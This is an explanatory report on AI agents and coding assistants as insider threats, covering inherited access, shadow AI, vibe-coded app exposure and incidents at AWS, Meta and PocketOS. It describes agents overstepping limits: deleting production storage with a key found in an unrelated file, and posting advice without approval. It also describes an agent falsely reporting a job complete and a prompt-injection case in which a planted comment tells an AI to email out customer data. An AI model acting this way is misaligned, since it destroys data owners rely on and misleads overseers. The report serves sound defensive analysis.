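# Insider threat from AI agents and coding assistants inside organisations

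## Insider threats, AI agents and the access they share

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or premises will use it in a way that harms the organisation, whether or not they mean to. Insiders are typically employees or contractors, and they are hard to guard against because locks, passwords and firewalls do little to stop people who already have access. AI agents complicate the problem because they usually work through an employee's own account, which gives software an insider's access. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, commands, browsers and business software. Employees with no technical training now direct agents that change company records and write company software.

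### Access, with or without intent

The official definitions differ in wording but apply much the same test. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. The threat is the potential for that person to use the access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT centre have studied insider cases since 2001. The seventh edition of their *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes access to "critical assets" that an individual may use "either maliciously or unintentionally" in ways that harm the organisation.

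The National Insider Threat Task Force dates from October 2011, when the US president ordered federal agencies that handle classified information to set up insider threat programmes. Its guide for organisations of all sizes, *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016), also defines insider threat by authorised access and includes unwitting insiders. Britain's protective security authority, NPSA, reviewed the literature and found that most definitions of an insider refer to access but not to malice.

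The definitions differ slightly. CISA and the CERT researchers include former employees, whereas the Task Force's wording covers only people who currently have access. Gardner and colleagues also distinguish the threat, which is a potential for harm, from insider risk, which they define as the likelihood and impact of that harm. The evidence behind the definitions is weighted towards deliberate acts. The CERT collection holds more than 3,000 incidents, and in each one a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. Honest mistakes seldom lead to either outcome, so the collection probably understates them.

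### How a request becomes a changed record

Suppose a sales analyst looks after a database of 40,000 customer records. Many customers appear twice, and staff have typed telephone numbers in half a dozen formats. The analyst types a request, called a prompt, asking an agent to merge the duplicates and make the numbers consistent.

The AI model behind the agent only takes in and produces text, so it cannot read or change the database directly. An ordinary program connects the two. It sends the model the prompt and a list of available tools, which here might be "search records", "edit record", "merge records" and "delete record". The model responds with a tool call, a short structured message that names one of the tools and fills in the details, such as a search for every customer with a particular surname. The program runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. The model then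 produces another tool call, this time to merge records 2,114 and 30,872, and the program passes it to the database. This loop may run thousands of times before the model produces a closing message saying that the work is done. Some agents pause for a permission prompt, a request that the user approve the next action before it runs.

For each tool call, the database checks which account is making it and what that account may do. It identifies the account by its credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens, and then checks its permissions, the list of things the account may read, change or delete. In the example, the analyst connected the agent to the database some weeks ago by clicking "allow". That click created an OAuth grant, a standing authorisation that lets the agent present a token instead of the analyst's password. The token is linked to the analyst's account, which has permission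 to edit customer records. The database therefore carries out the merge and adds a line naming the analyst to its audit log, the record of which account did what, and when.

An agent has inherited access when it acts under its user's account, with all of the user's permissions. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents which employees build inside customer databases, project trackers and automation tools often work this way. The finding comes from usage data that Nudge Security, a security software vendor, gathered from its own customers. An agent that a sales manager builds can reach whatever the manager can, and it may keep that access after the manager changes roles. The grant lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. Some platforms give agents their own accounts, and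 there are several ways to delegate access more narrowly.

For the analyst's request, inherited access produces roughly the following picture.

| System | Whose account it sees | What it can show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The AI service | The analyst's login to that service | The prompt and the tool calls, if the organisation keeps them |
| The company's sign-in system | The analyst, as on any other day | No separate entry for the agent |
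| The customer database | The analyst | Each change, under the analyst's name |
| Security software on the analyst's laptop | Nobody, if the agent runs in the cloud; the analyst, if it runs on the laptop | Nothing in the first case, programs and files in the second |

A coding assistant is an AI agent or tool that writes, changes and runs software for its user. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot among the agents that run on employees' own machines. To carry out the analyst's request, a coding assistant might write a short script that downloads the whole customer table, finds the duplicates and uploads a clean version. The analyst can use the script without understanding its code. It runs under the analyst's login, so it can open any file the analyst can, and some of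 those files may contain credentials for other systems.

An agent's reach, meaning everything it could read, change or delete with the credentials available to it, can be wider than anyone planned. In *AI Insider Threat*, written for GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for managing credentials, McDaniel (2026) points out that keys left in configuration files, logs and open command-line sessions can let an agent act as somebody else. Even carefully written official permissions may therefore describe only part of what an agent can do.

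Least privilege, an established security rule, means that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. To tidy the records, the agent needs to search, merge, and edit names and telephone numbers, for perhaps an afternoon. It does not need to delete customers, export the table or send email. The analyst's account probably allows all three, because the analyst's job calls for each at some point. Inherited access therefore tends to break the rule even where the organisation has set the employee's permissions sensibly, because an account that fits a whole job is too broad for almost any single task within it. One control Riley describes is a Microsoft feature, announced in October 2026, that gives an agent the access one task requires and withdraws it when the task ends.

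### Five ways the same task can go wrong

Now suppose that the tidying ends badly, with customer data lost or in the wrong hands. Quite different events could lie behind the damage.

It may have been an honest mistake. The analyst gave a sensible instruction and the agent followed it plausibly, but it merged a father and son who share a name and an address into one customer, and the son's contracts disappeared into the father's file. CISA's examples of accidental harm are similarly ordinary, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. The agency accepts that organisations can make such accidents rarer but cannot prevent them all.

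Carelessness differs from an honest mistake because the analyst knows the rules. Company rules require a backup before any bulk change and a check of every merge. The backup takes an hour, so the analyst skips it, then approves two hundred permission prompts without reading them. CISA applies the term negligence to insiders who generally know the policies but choose to ignore them. The harm to the records may be exactly the same as from an honest mistake.

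An analyst who has accepted a job with a competitor might also use the tidying as cover for deliberate misuse. While the agent is working on the duplicates, the analyst asks it to pick out every customer whose contract expires within six months and save the list to a private account. Such misuse predates AI agents. The Task Force's guide mentions an insider who left her company with the names of thousands of clients and used them to win favour with prospective employers.

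An outsider could obtain the same list through an unsuspecting analyst. If the database stores comments from a form on the company's website, the outsider could submit a comment telling any AI system that processes the record to send the customer list to a particular address. When the analyst's agent reads the record, the model receives both the analyst's instructions and the customer's data as text, so it may treat the comment as an instruction and, if it has an email tool, send the list. This attack, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them, is called prompt injection. The analyst has not colluded with anyone, so the case does not fit CISA's separate category of collusive threats, which covers insiders who collaborate with an outside party to compromise the organisation.

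Finally, the agent may act against its user's wishes with no outsider involved. Suppose the analyst writes "do not delete anything", but the agent fails to merge some duplicates, deletes them and reports that the job is complete. This is a form of misalignment, which *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model's goals and actions departing from what its developers or deployers intended. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake when the instruction is vague, because people can disagree about what the analyst wanted, but a plain prohibition leaves much less room for disagreement.

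These cases can overlap. The careless approval of two hundred prompts may be what lets the planted comment succeed. The database's audit log may look much the same in every case, with the analyst's account making many permitted requests in a short time. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when credentials are legitimate, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a simple mistake or a compromised account.

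### Three views of what agents change

People who work in security disagree about how much of this is new. One view is that agents only inherit access problems that organisations already had. Cosgrove (2026) states this view in the title of an opinion piece, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, although its summary line allows that agents "amplify" the existing risks. The analyst's example supports this view. The account had too much access before any agent used it, and a colleague who borrowed the analyst's password would have left the same misleading log. The remedies are familiar too. In 2021, Gardner and colleagues included least privilege, strict account management and close monitoring of privileged users among their 22 recommended practices. If this view is right, an organisation's main task is to finish work on permissions that it should have done anyway.

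Others hold that the human is still the insider but can now do much more. People have commonly had permission to do more than they had the time or skill for. The analyst may always have been entitled to read all 40,000 records, for example, but unable to sort them by value and write a script to copy the best ones. An agent can do the labour and the programming, both for a thief and for a well-meaning employee who gives a bad instruction. The Nudge Security report that Markovic covers calls many agents "an extension of the people who build them", and the company's technology chief, Jaime Blasco, stresses that such agents act for the employee "continuously". On this view, checking that an employee's permissions are correct on paper is not enough, because permissions that were tolerable at human speed may not be tolerable when an agent can use them.

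A third group regards the agent itself as a new kind of insider. Microsoft, which sells security products for agents, is the most prominent proponent of this idea. Abdo (2026) makes the claim in the title of *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, and Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda* (2026) explains that agents can make mistakes and that others can manipulate or compromise them. Riley reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urged companies in an essay of 10 October 2026 to treat AI models as insider risks and to keep the safeguards outside the model. McDaniel reaches the same conclusion from the definitions, arguing that if access makes an insider and intent does not matter, an agent with trusted access qualifies. On this view, the organisation should identify, limit and watch the agent itself, whatever it thinks of the employee.

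CISA's definition refers to "any person" and the CERT researchers' to "an individual", so read literally, both exclude software. That does not quite settle the point in McDaniel's favour, because supporters of the third view can reply that the definitions date from a time when only people held this kind of access. Pistillo and colleagues therefore treat the wording as a gap for governments to close.

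In September 2026, CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* for the first time since 2020, and accounts of the new material on AI vary. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes warnings that privileged insiders could corrupt the data used to train AI models, alter the models, or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* describes the material more narrowly, as covering AI that people use to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld also gives the narrower description and adds that the guide does not yet cover the insider risk that AI systems themselves create.

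## Finding the agents and employee-built software in use

An organisation cannot limit or monitor an agent it does not know about. Many agents and apps can now reach company data without anyone buying or installing software or asking the IT department, so they do not appear in the organisation's usual software records.

### Software that bypasses the software team

Employees who once had to ask programmers for a small internal tool, or make do with a spreadsheet, can now build one themselves on a site such as Lovable, Replit or Base44. They describe the tool in ordinary language and an AI model writes it, a practice called vibe coding. One click on "publish" puts the tool on the web. The Hacker News (2026), in an article contributed by the security company Red Access, gives the example of a finance team that builds a dashboard for a board meeting and pulls invoice data into it.

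Employee-built software means the apps, scripts and agents that staff outside the software teams make with AI tools. It only partly overlaps with shadow AI, which means AI tools used at work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. For example, a company can approve a platform for building apps and still know nothing about the apps its staff make there.

Before anyone used the finance dashboard, a software team would have a second programmer read the code and would decide who may log in. It would also name an owner for the dashboard and plan how to switch it off. The finance team probably does none of this, and the AI tool will not necessarily make up for it. Joel Margolis, a security researcher quoted in WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, says such tools do what users ask and do not go out of their way to do it securely.

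Without code review, nobody notices that the program sends a database key to every visitor's browser, a flaw that one engineer describes in TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore*. If there is no login, anyone who finds the address can read the invoices. With no owner and no end date, the dashboard may stay online and connected to the accounts system long after its builder has moved to another job. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found missing or incomplete checks on what users may do in 64% of the apps it examined, and faulty login or session checks in 51.5%.

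### The Red Access study

Red Access came across exposed apps while researching shadow AI for its customers and released its results in May 2026. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the hosting company Netlify let users publish under the companies' own domains. According to WIRED, the researchers searched Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms. They found about 380,000 publicly accessible assets, including apps, databases and related infrastructure, and singled out about 5,000 of them.

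Press accounts disagree about how many of the 5,000 apps contained sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* describes all of them as "containing sensitive corporate data", and VentureBeat's *5,000 vibe-coded apps just proved shadow AI is the new S3 bucket* does the same, giving a rate of 1.3% of all the assets. WIRED describes more than 5,000 apps with virtually no security, of which around 40%, or close to 2,000, seemed to expose private data. Red Access's own article supports WIRED's lower count. Red Access found that roughly 5,000 assets "looked corporate" and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data, which is about 0.5% of all the assets and 40% of the corporate-looking ones.

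The figure of 2,000 counts apps that only appeared to hold sensitive data. WIRED found several of them still online but could not confirm that their contents were real. Axios verified some exposed apps, including one with internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. Red Access says the apparent owners of a few dozen apps confirmed the exposure when it contacted them. The search missed apps on domains that users had bought themselves. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, thinks there are thousands of these apps. His company sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity, so it has an interest in a large figure.

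Netlify did not respond to either outlet. The other three platforms did not deny that the apps were open to the public, but they put the responsibility on users. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. Lovable said that creators are ultimately responsible for configuring their apps, and told Axios that the report it received contained no addresses it could investigate. Wix, which owns Base44, said that switching off access controls is a deliberate act, and that two of the examples looked like test sites or held AI-generated data. But the researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public by default. If so, an employee could expose a customer list without choosing to make the app public.

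A firm with 400 employee-built apps cannot safely use the study's overall rates to estimate how many are exposed, whether it takes the reported 1.3% (about five apps) or the corrected 0.5% (about two). The study's 380,000 assets came from the general public and included such things as a couple's holiday plan, whereas a firm's apps handle its business. The sample also contained only public assets that a search engine could find, while some of the firm's 400 may sit behind a login. If 50 of the 400 were open to anyone and resembled the corporate-looking apps in the study, the 40% rate would give 20 exposures. Apps in one firm may also share a platform and its default settings, so nearly all of them could be safe or nearly all exposed. The firm would get a better answer by opening each of the 400 addresses in a browser that is not signed in to anything and checking what is visible.

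### Approved building at GenAI.mil

That check needs a list of addresses, and an employer that provides the building platform gets much of the list automatically. The largest public example is GenAI.mil, the AI platform that the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, opened to its workforce on 9 December 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that a pop-up announced the platform so abruptly that people in one army office wondered whether hackers had sent it.

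The department later added Agent Designer, a tool based on Google's Gemini. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* told all three million personnel that they could build agents with "absolutely no coding experience needed" and share them with their teams for immediate use. According to an unnamed official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026), staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions (a session is one use of an agent by one person). Popular agents drafted routine staff documents such as lessons-learned reports.

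A second official, Jacob Glassman, also gave a figure of 100,000 agents but put the period at two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He said staff are "pressurized to use it" and conceded that there might not be firm measurements of the gains.

The agents are authorised for Impact Level 5, which, as Pistillo and colleagues note, covers the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Officials cite that authorisation and the work of a test and evaluation team as safeguards. But staff were creating roughly 3,000 agents a day, too many for any team to examine each one closely. Agents had averaged only about 11 sessions each, and because popular agents can account for thousands of sessions a week, many of the others have probably had very little use. An employer can therefore use an approved platform to count its agents, but someone still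 has to find out which ones matter and which to remove.

### Taking an inventory

Few organisations have all their building in one place. Most need to combine several searches, each with its own blind spots.

**Sign-in grants.** Employees connect outside services to their work accounts by clicking "allow", and an administrator can usually list these services and the permissions each one received. The list would include the agent from the earlier example that tidied the sales analyst's customer records. The administrator should also search the customer database and other large systems, because some keep their own lists of connections. These lists do not show whether anyone still uses an agent, and they leave out tools that staff run through personal accounts. *Shadow AI Agents* (Borah, 2026), written for the AI security vendor Akto, points out that an agent on a personal account can still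 work on any company file its user has already downloaded.

**Installed tools.** Security software on company laptops can list known products such as Claude Code and Codex. *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026) reports that the security vendor Netskope found Claude Code in 75% of organisations and Codex in 58%, up from negligible levels a year earlier. Home-made agents are much harder to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared the traces that two agents left on one Windows computer. Claude Code left six kinds of evidence, including an installation record, configuration folders and a history of use. A short Python script that behaved in the same way left only two kinds, a connection to an AI service and the commands it ran, and both disappeared when the script stopped.

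Behaviour alone does not identify such a script, because ordinary software also holds connections open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis demonstrated this by pairing agents with "behavioural twins", programs that did the same things while connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider, flagged none of the twins and caught all 12 test agents in most runs. It caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three, and it cannot detect agents inside virtual machines or in the cloud. The test used a single workstation, so it is better evidence of where this kind of search fails than of how often it fails.

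**Keys in use.** A program can also connect with an API key, a long password made for software. Most systems that issue keys can list them, and many record when each was last used. On laptops, a scan can look for settings whose names end in "API_KEY". Canale and Soulis's detector records that such a key exists but never copies its value. This is a sensible rule for any inventory, since a thief could use a list of working keys. A key does not identify the program using it, so two agents that share a key look like one.

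**Public hosting domains.** The firm can repeat Red Access's search on itself by searching the platforms' domains for the names of the company, its products and its main customers. TechTarget also suggests checking card statements for platform subscriptions and looking for company email addresses registered on the platforms. The search misses apps that never mention the company, sit on their own domains or have not been indexed by a search engine, and the other two checks miss free accounts registered under private addresses. Network logs show that an employee visited Lovable but not what the employee published there, and Red Access warns that monitoring tools tend to record all the custom apps on a platform as one approved vendor.

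**Staff interviews.** Staff can explain why an agent exists and whether anyone would miss it, which no scan can recover. Red Access recommends asking the whole workforce what they have built and making clear that the purpose is an inventory, not an audit. TechTarget also recommends that managers explain what happens to teams that fail to register their apps, but giving that warning before the interviews could make staff less candid. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 61% said they had avoided revealing their use of AI at work. Interviews also miss agents and apps that former employees left running.

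The same app may appear in several of these searches under different names. Matching entries by employee and connected system removes most duplicates. An agent that appears in the sign-in grants but that nobody mentions in an interview is worth checking early, because it may no longer have an owner.

### Recording owner, purpose and reach

Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed that an organisation needs a register of its agents, showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is active. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), written for small and medium-sized companies, adds a statement of purpose, separate business and technical owners, and a way to switch the agent off. If the sales analyst had also built an app to track contract renewals, its entry might look like this.

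| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What and where | Renewals tracker, a vibe-coded app at a public web address |
| Business owner | Head of sales operations |
| Technical owner | The analyst who built it |
| Purpose | List contracts that expire in the next 60 days, every Monday |
| Connection | Sign-in grant to the customer database, under the analyst's account |
| Reach | Read, change, export and delete all 40,000 customer records |
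| Who can open it | Anyone with the address |
| Last used | Monday of this week |
| Removal | When the sales team's new software arrives: revoke the grant, then delete the app and its copy of the data |

The analyst can explain what the agent is for, but the organisation has to check the permissions on its credentials to find out what it can access, because builders tend to describe what an agent does and not what it could do. Narrower credentials can bring that access closer to what the agent needs. Adding the missing login is more urgent, and the analyst should do it the same day.

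Requiring employees to fill in a form before they start an agent will not keep the register complete. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that, because an agent may exist for only one task, people will either skip such a step or find it so slow that they run the agent elsewhere. The organisation therefore needs to repeat its searches and compile the register from the results.

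The removal line matters more than it may seem. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next:

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(this month) + ρA

Here A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, ρ is the number of tools each of them creates in a month, and δ is the share of tools that disappears each month. A fraction φ of the tools are themselves agents, and each of those creates σ more tools a month without human involvement. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially. If it is smaller, the total levels off once A stops rising. In one example, raising δ from 5% to 15% a month stops the exponential growth, but the total still settles at ten tools per employee. The researchers chose these values to show how the model behaves and know of no measurement of σ, so the exponential growth remains hypothetical. Even without agents that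 create more tools on their own, a firm ends up with many more tools if they are easy to build and rarely removed.

### Banning tools or approving them

Managers who see a long register may want to ban the tools altogether. The best argument for blocking comes from Netskope, which sells blocking software. According to its 2026 annual threat report, 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps. The number of AI apps Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number used by the average organisation rose from six to eight. Netskope concludes that blocking has generally been very effective. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because few organisations would have adopted hundreds of new apps even without blocking.

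The same report contains evidence for offering approved tools. Over the year, the share of AI users with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%, and the share using personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47%. But the total number of users tripled, so these averages imply that the number of people using personal apps rose by about 80%. Later in 2026, *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks* (Gomez, 2026), from another security vendor, Akamai, reported a similar level, with nearly half of workplace AI conversations using personal accounts.

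There is little direct evidence on outright bans, but it supports the same conclusion. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as doing nothing special. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included only eight participants whose employers prohibited AI, some of whom admitted to using it secretly. They had a stronger reason than most to do so, because they relied on the tools to keep up at work.

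Blocking a particular service makes sense when it has no business use or when staff already have a good substitute. A blanket ban is harder to defend because it gives employees a reason to hide the apps that the inventory is meant to find. An approved building platform that requires a login by default would prevent the most common failure in the Red Access study, though tools can accumulate quickly on such a platform, as they did on GenAI.mil. When an employee runs an agent outside the platform, Canale and Soulis's detector shows them a company policy notice to acknowledge and leaves the agent running.

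## Accidents caused by agents with valid permissions

An agent can be listed in the company's register, with a named owner and an approved purpose, and still do serious damage using valid permissions. This happened in three incidents between December 2025 and April 2026, all at companies with professional software engineers. In two of them, an agent reportedly deleted part of production, the live systems that customers use. In the third, an agent only gave advice, and an employee acted on it.

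### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells a coding assistant called Kiro that its own engineers also use. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. According to Engadget's summary of that report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", which is the servers and settings a service runs on. The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. Neither the newspaper's sources nor Amazon has made the engineers' exact request public.

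Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, an extract from another news report, says that the coding agent Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but that it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than anyone expected. AWS told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a named set of permissions that an account can take on.

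Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report appeared. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon said the event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which tracks cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless its users configure it otherwise (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool*).

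These accounts conflict less than the dispute suggests, since both describe an engineer using Kiro with excessive permissions and an interruption in December. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give its length. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent deleted an environment. That detail therefore depends on the newspaper's anonymous sources. Neither side has explained how AWS restored the service.

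Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the December outage was at least the second in recent months to involve the company's AI tools. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says an earlier Amazon reply attributed "incidents", in the plural, to user error, but the plural may be TechRadar's own. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without an internal report to compare them against.

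AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. The new rule is consistent with Amazon's explanation, but it also implies that one badly assigned role had been enough for an engineer, or that engineer's agent, to change a live service without review.

### Meta, March 2026

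The Information based its report of the Meta incident on internal communications and an incident report. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, quoting The Verge, adds that only the engineer was supposed to see the reply.

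A Meta employee followed incorrect advice from an AI agent, and for nearly two hours staff could reach company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

Accounts differ on how much of this the agent did. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) describes a rogue agent that "acted without approval", which a reader could take to mean that it changed the access settings itself. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent only answered a question. In the same remarks, reprinted in Futurism's *Panic Stations*, the spokesperson blamed the engineer who acted on the answer for not making other checks, and said the employee knew the answer came from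 a bot. Accounts also differ on who asked the agent and who followed its advice. OODA Loop says the employee who had posted the question followed the advice. *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, merges the two employees into one engineer who consulted the agent directly.

The Information's report and Meta's statement are compatible on the main point, that the agent published advice without permission and a person with valid access then followed it and exposed the data. Neither includes the advice itself or the name of the person whose account the agent used to post it. There was no permission prompt before the agent posted, and no check on an employee who was about to open sensitive data to colleagues. According to INCIBE, Meta's security teams detected and closed the exposure after about two hours. Meta says nobody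 mishandled user data.

Amazon's shopping site had a similar accident at about the same time. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki before one of several outages. In the same statement, Amazon describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and blames systems that let a user's error spread too far. At both companies, the harmful change went through an employee's permissions, so restricting an agent to reading and answering would not have prevented it.

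### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes an accident there in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS was using the coding assistant Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials did not match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

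The agent needed a key for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key, but Crane writes in his post that it was a Railway token he had created to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete production storage. Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) confirms that it was a Railway token and adds that it gave access to everything in the customer's account, the widest scope the company offers. Crane maintains that the scope of Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

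The agent used the token to delete the production volume in a single request, which took nine seconds. A person who deletes a volume from Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it, but requests sent directly by software had no such delay and no confirmation step. According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old.

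The data loss was temporary. Some later accounts describe it as permanent because Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway also held disaster backups on separate storage. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the company used them to restore the data in about an hour that weekend. Railway says the customer has all its data back, and ACS, the Australian Computer Society's publication, reports that Crane later confirmed that the more recent data had been recovered. Railway has since made deletions by software reversible for 48 hours and now also delays deleting backups.

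Crane's post gives much weight to the agent's "confession". When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its rules. This reply is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is accurate. Also, the only safety rule it quotes in full forbids destructive "git commands" (commands for managing versions of code), and a request to Railway is not a git command. The recorded request and the scope of the token are firmer evidence.

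### How the damage happens

Overly broad permissions often do little harm when an engineer has them, because people usually pause before doing something they cannot reverse. A database or hosting service cannot detect whether the user has paused, and an agent using the same account may delete storage without first checking whether a business depends on it.

Requests such as "Fix this fault" often specify what should change but not what must be preserved. Deleting a faulty environment and building a new one can be a good repair in staging, where nothing of value is lost. Doing the same in production also satisfies the literal request, even if it destroys something the organisation needs.

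The deletion took nine seconds, so an employee watching the agent's output would probably have read about it too late to stop it. Recovery depends on whether a copy survives somewhere the agent's credentials don't give it access.

| Condition | AWS | Meta | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions that relied on someone's caution | A role broader than intended | An employee who could open sensitive data to colleagues | A token for web domains that could delete storage |
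| A goal that left limits unstated | "Certain changes"; exact request unknown | Analyse a question; any limit on posting unknown | Complete a staging task despite a credential fault |
| An action that was quick and hard to undo | Reported deletion, 13-hour outage | Exposure, which nobody can undo for data already seen | Deletion in nine seconds |
| Backups within reach | Unknown | Not relevant, as nothing was deleted | Yes, but separate disaster backups survived |

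Only PocketOS clearly meets all four conditions. An accident the month before suggests that PocketOS's backup problem was not limited to Railway. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's production systems and their backups while its founder was moving the site to another server. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers from written instructions, so one set of permissions covered both the data and the backups.

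Removing any one of these conditions would have limited the damage at PocketOS. Railway would have refused the request if the token had covered only web domains. If the 48-hour delay had applied to deletions requested by software, Crane could have reversed the deletion on Friday afternoon.

### Would a person have done the same?

Amazon argues in its defence that the same issue "could occur" without AI. That is true, but a company deciding whether to use agents also needs to know how likely it is. For each incident, it is useful to ask whether a competent person with the same access would probably have done the same thing.

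If the report that an agent deleted an AWS environment is accurate, an engineer who knew that customers were using it would probably have tried a smaller repair first or asked a colleague. But the exact fault is unknown, and rebuilding may have been more reasonable than it looks from outside. In Amazon's defence, ordinary software with broad permissions can also cause damage. According to Engadget, the company blamed a larger, 15-hour outage in October 2025 on a bug in its automation software. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production without peer review, "AI or not".

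The case against "user error" is much stronger at PocketOS. The agent ran into a login problem during a test, searched an unrelated file for somebody's key, and used it to delete storage without checking what was on it. Engineers have deleted production databases by mistake, but it is hard to imagine many of them doing it this way. Abdelwahab similarly argues that people know production and staging mean different things even where the software treats them alike. Abdelwahab's employer benefits from an explanation that blames the agent, but Crane, who blames Railway and Cursor, gives the same account of how the agent found the key. When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it".

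The user-error argument is strongest in the Meta case, because a person took the step that exposed the data and a colleague's mistaken forum post could have led to the same result. But user error does not fully explain the incident. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer who asked for it, that engineer could have noticed the mistake before anyone else read it.

Amazon may well be right that the permissions were at fault, but agents are no less of a concern. When a role is too broad, an agent looking for a way to finish a task may use the dangerous part within hours, even though an engineer could hold the same role for years without using it.

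### Reports from the second half of 2026

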